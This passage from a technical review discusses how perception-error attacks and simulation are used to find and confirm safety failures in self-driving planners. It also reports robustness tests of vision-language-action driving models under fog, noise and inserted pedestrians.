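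The attacks refined by the random search are harder to check, because they require particular shifts at particular moments. Neither Sadeghi and colleagues nor Hanselmann and colleagues reports searching unused logs for the specific patterns in their attacks. A public dataset may also be too small. If it contains 60 left turns across an oncoming car and the pattern appears in none of them, the true rate could still be about 5%. A company with millions of recorded drives could detect much lower rates.

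Another check is to recreate the scene and run the real detector on it. Engineers could take a recording of a street, insert a car where the attack needs one, and render the camera images. They could also vary the car's colour, the light and the background to estimate how often the detector makes the error in that situation. If it missed the car for as long as the attack requires in 12 of 1,000 versions, the error rate would be 1.2% for those versions, but the rate in real traffic could be different.

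The detector might also fail because of the rendering. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) controls for this by running detectors on re-rendered versions of the original views, so any loss of accuracy comes from the rendering rather than from a change in the scene. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) runs a complete driving system on reconstructed scenes, including several high-risk ones. Neither paper aims to confirm failures found with an error model, but their methods would suit that purpose.

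*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) first looks for failures in a simple simulator, then uses them to guide a search in a more accurate one. Rejecting failures caused only by the simple simulator's inaccuracy takes little computation. The paper suggests that this could work even if the simple simulator has a much simpler perception system. *SimFusion* (2026) also combines simulators of different accuracy. Across three case studies, it found 2.1 times as many failures on average as testing only in the more accurate simulator. An error model could replace the simple simulator, and the failures it finds could then be checked with rendered images and the real detector.

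### Other planners, trackers and later frames

A failure found with one planner may not occur with another. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* gave two published planners detections from a fast detector mode and a more thorough one. The choice of mode changed the safety result for the Intelligent Driver Model in only 5 of 1,440 situations, but PDM-Closed was much more sensitive to it. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses hypothetical objects to find the parts of an image that matter to a planner. The regions it selected for a controller that brakes along a straight path were 14–22 percentage points less precise when used for a controller that follows a curved path.

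What a failure implies about the real vehicle also depends on how the test handles tracking. EMPERROR sends its boxes directly to the planner, so a duplicate car that exists for one frame can cause a crash. Many trackers would discard that car because they report an object only after several detections. But a test without a tracker would miss the false speeds that a tracker can infer from a series of small shifts in position. The tracker in Sadeghi and colleagues' tests receives the true values of everything except position and heading, so the tests leave out a detector's velocity errors, which might add to the danger or contradict the false motion and prevent the crash.

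In a single-frame test, the planner has no chance to correct itself. For example, a vehicle in a queue plans to move forward 2.6 m in three seconds because the car ahead seems to be leaving. At constant acceleration, it would move only 7 cm in the first half-second, so it can stop well before it hits anything if the next object list is correct. EMPERROR's attack therefore finds dangerous plans, which lead to collisions only if the error lasts or the vehicle has no time to recover.

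Results for single plans can also be too optimistic. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, further training raised a planner's open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop driving its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The score covered the whole planned path, but the vehicle followed only the beginning of each plan before the planner made a new one. A slight speed error at the start of each plan had little effect on the score but accumulated over the drive.

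Hanselmann and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed their attack's objective by hand to cause collisions, so it does not search for other failures, such as running a red light or stopping for no reason with nobody nearby. They suggest learning a more general measure of bad driving from data.

### Planners that do not read an object list

The method requires an object list, and many newer driving systems don't have one. Some pass learned features (long arrays of numbers) from perception to planning, and others use a single network to go from camera images to a path. Sadeghi and colleagues exclude such end-to-end systems, and Hanselmann and colleagues name learned features as a possible extension of EMPERROR.

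That extension would make plausibility harder to judge. An engineer can compare a box that is 2 m too far away with the detector's usual errors. A feature has no true value to compare it with, and its meaning can change each time the network is retrained. The alternative is to change the images themselves, which keeps the whole network in the test but loses most of the speed of an error model.

*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changed the appearance of driving scenes, such as the weather or light, while leaving their geometry almost the same. Existing planners often did significantly worse on the altered scenes. An error model that depends only on the positions of objects would treat the original and altered scenes as identical.

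In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model. Such models take camera images and produce a planned path, in this case with a written explanation. They added noise, fog or a change in brightness to the images of 1,996 recorded scenes. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path was 2.00 m with clean images and 2.01 to 2.30 m with altered ones.

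Despite this small increase, some individual plans changed a lot. The explanation changed in 34% of the cases, and in those the new plan differed from the original by 21.8 m on average, against 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. These figures combine the shifts of all 64 points on the path, so dividing by √64 gives a shift of about 2.7 m per point, against 0.5 m. Some of these changes may not be due to the disturbance, because the model's word choice is partly random. The researchers fixed the random seed, but a tiny change in the image can still lead to a different explanation. Running the clean images with different seeds would show how much the plans vary without the disturbance.

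In *When and How Severely* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj divided the same results by situation. At stop signals, the average path error stayed within 15% of normal even at the highest noise level. For lane keeping, it stayed within 15% only up to the second-highest level. Yet when the explanation changed, 11.8% of the plans at stop signals fell into the two groups with the largest shifts, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. A single noise limit for all situations would not reflect this difference. Neither study counts collisions, so a large shift may be harmless or even an improvement.

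*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real images, in the vehicle's path, and compared each model's plans for the edited and original images. For four of the six models, the share of safe plans rose by less than 6 percentage points when the object was visible. The largest rise was 36 points, by Alpamayo 1.5 for a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, and 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

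Theodoridis and colleagues checked whether unrealistic images could explain the failures. A standard detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. They also took 308 unaltered images with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed reported to one of the models, ReCogDrive, so that a collision was imminent. ReCogDrive produced a safe plan in 6.8% of these cases, and in 54.2% after brief training on emergency braking.

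The two Alpamayo models' explanations usually included the inserted pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but most of their plans did not brake hard enough. For these pedestrians, the failure came mainly after the model had recognised the hazard. A search limited to detection errors does not test for this kind of failure, which can happen even when perception is correct.
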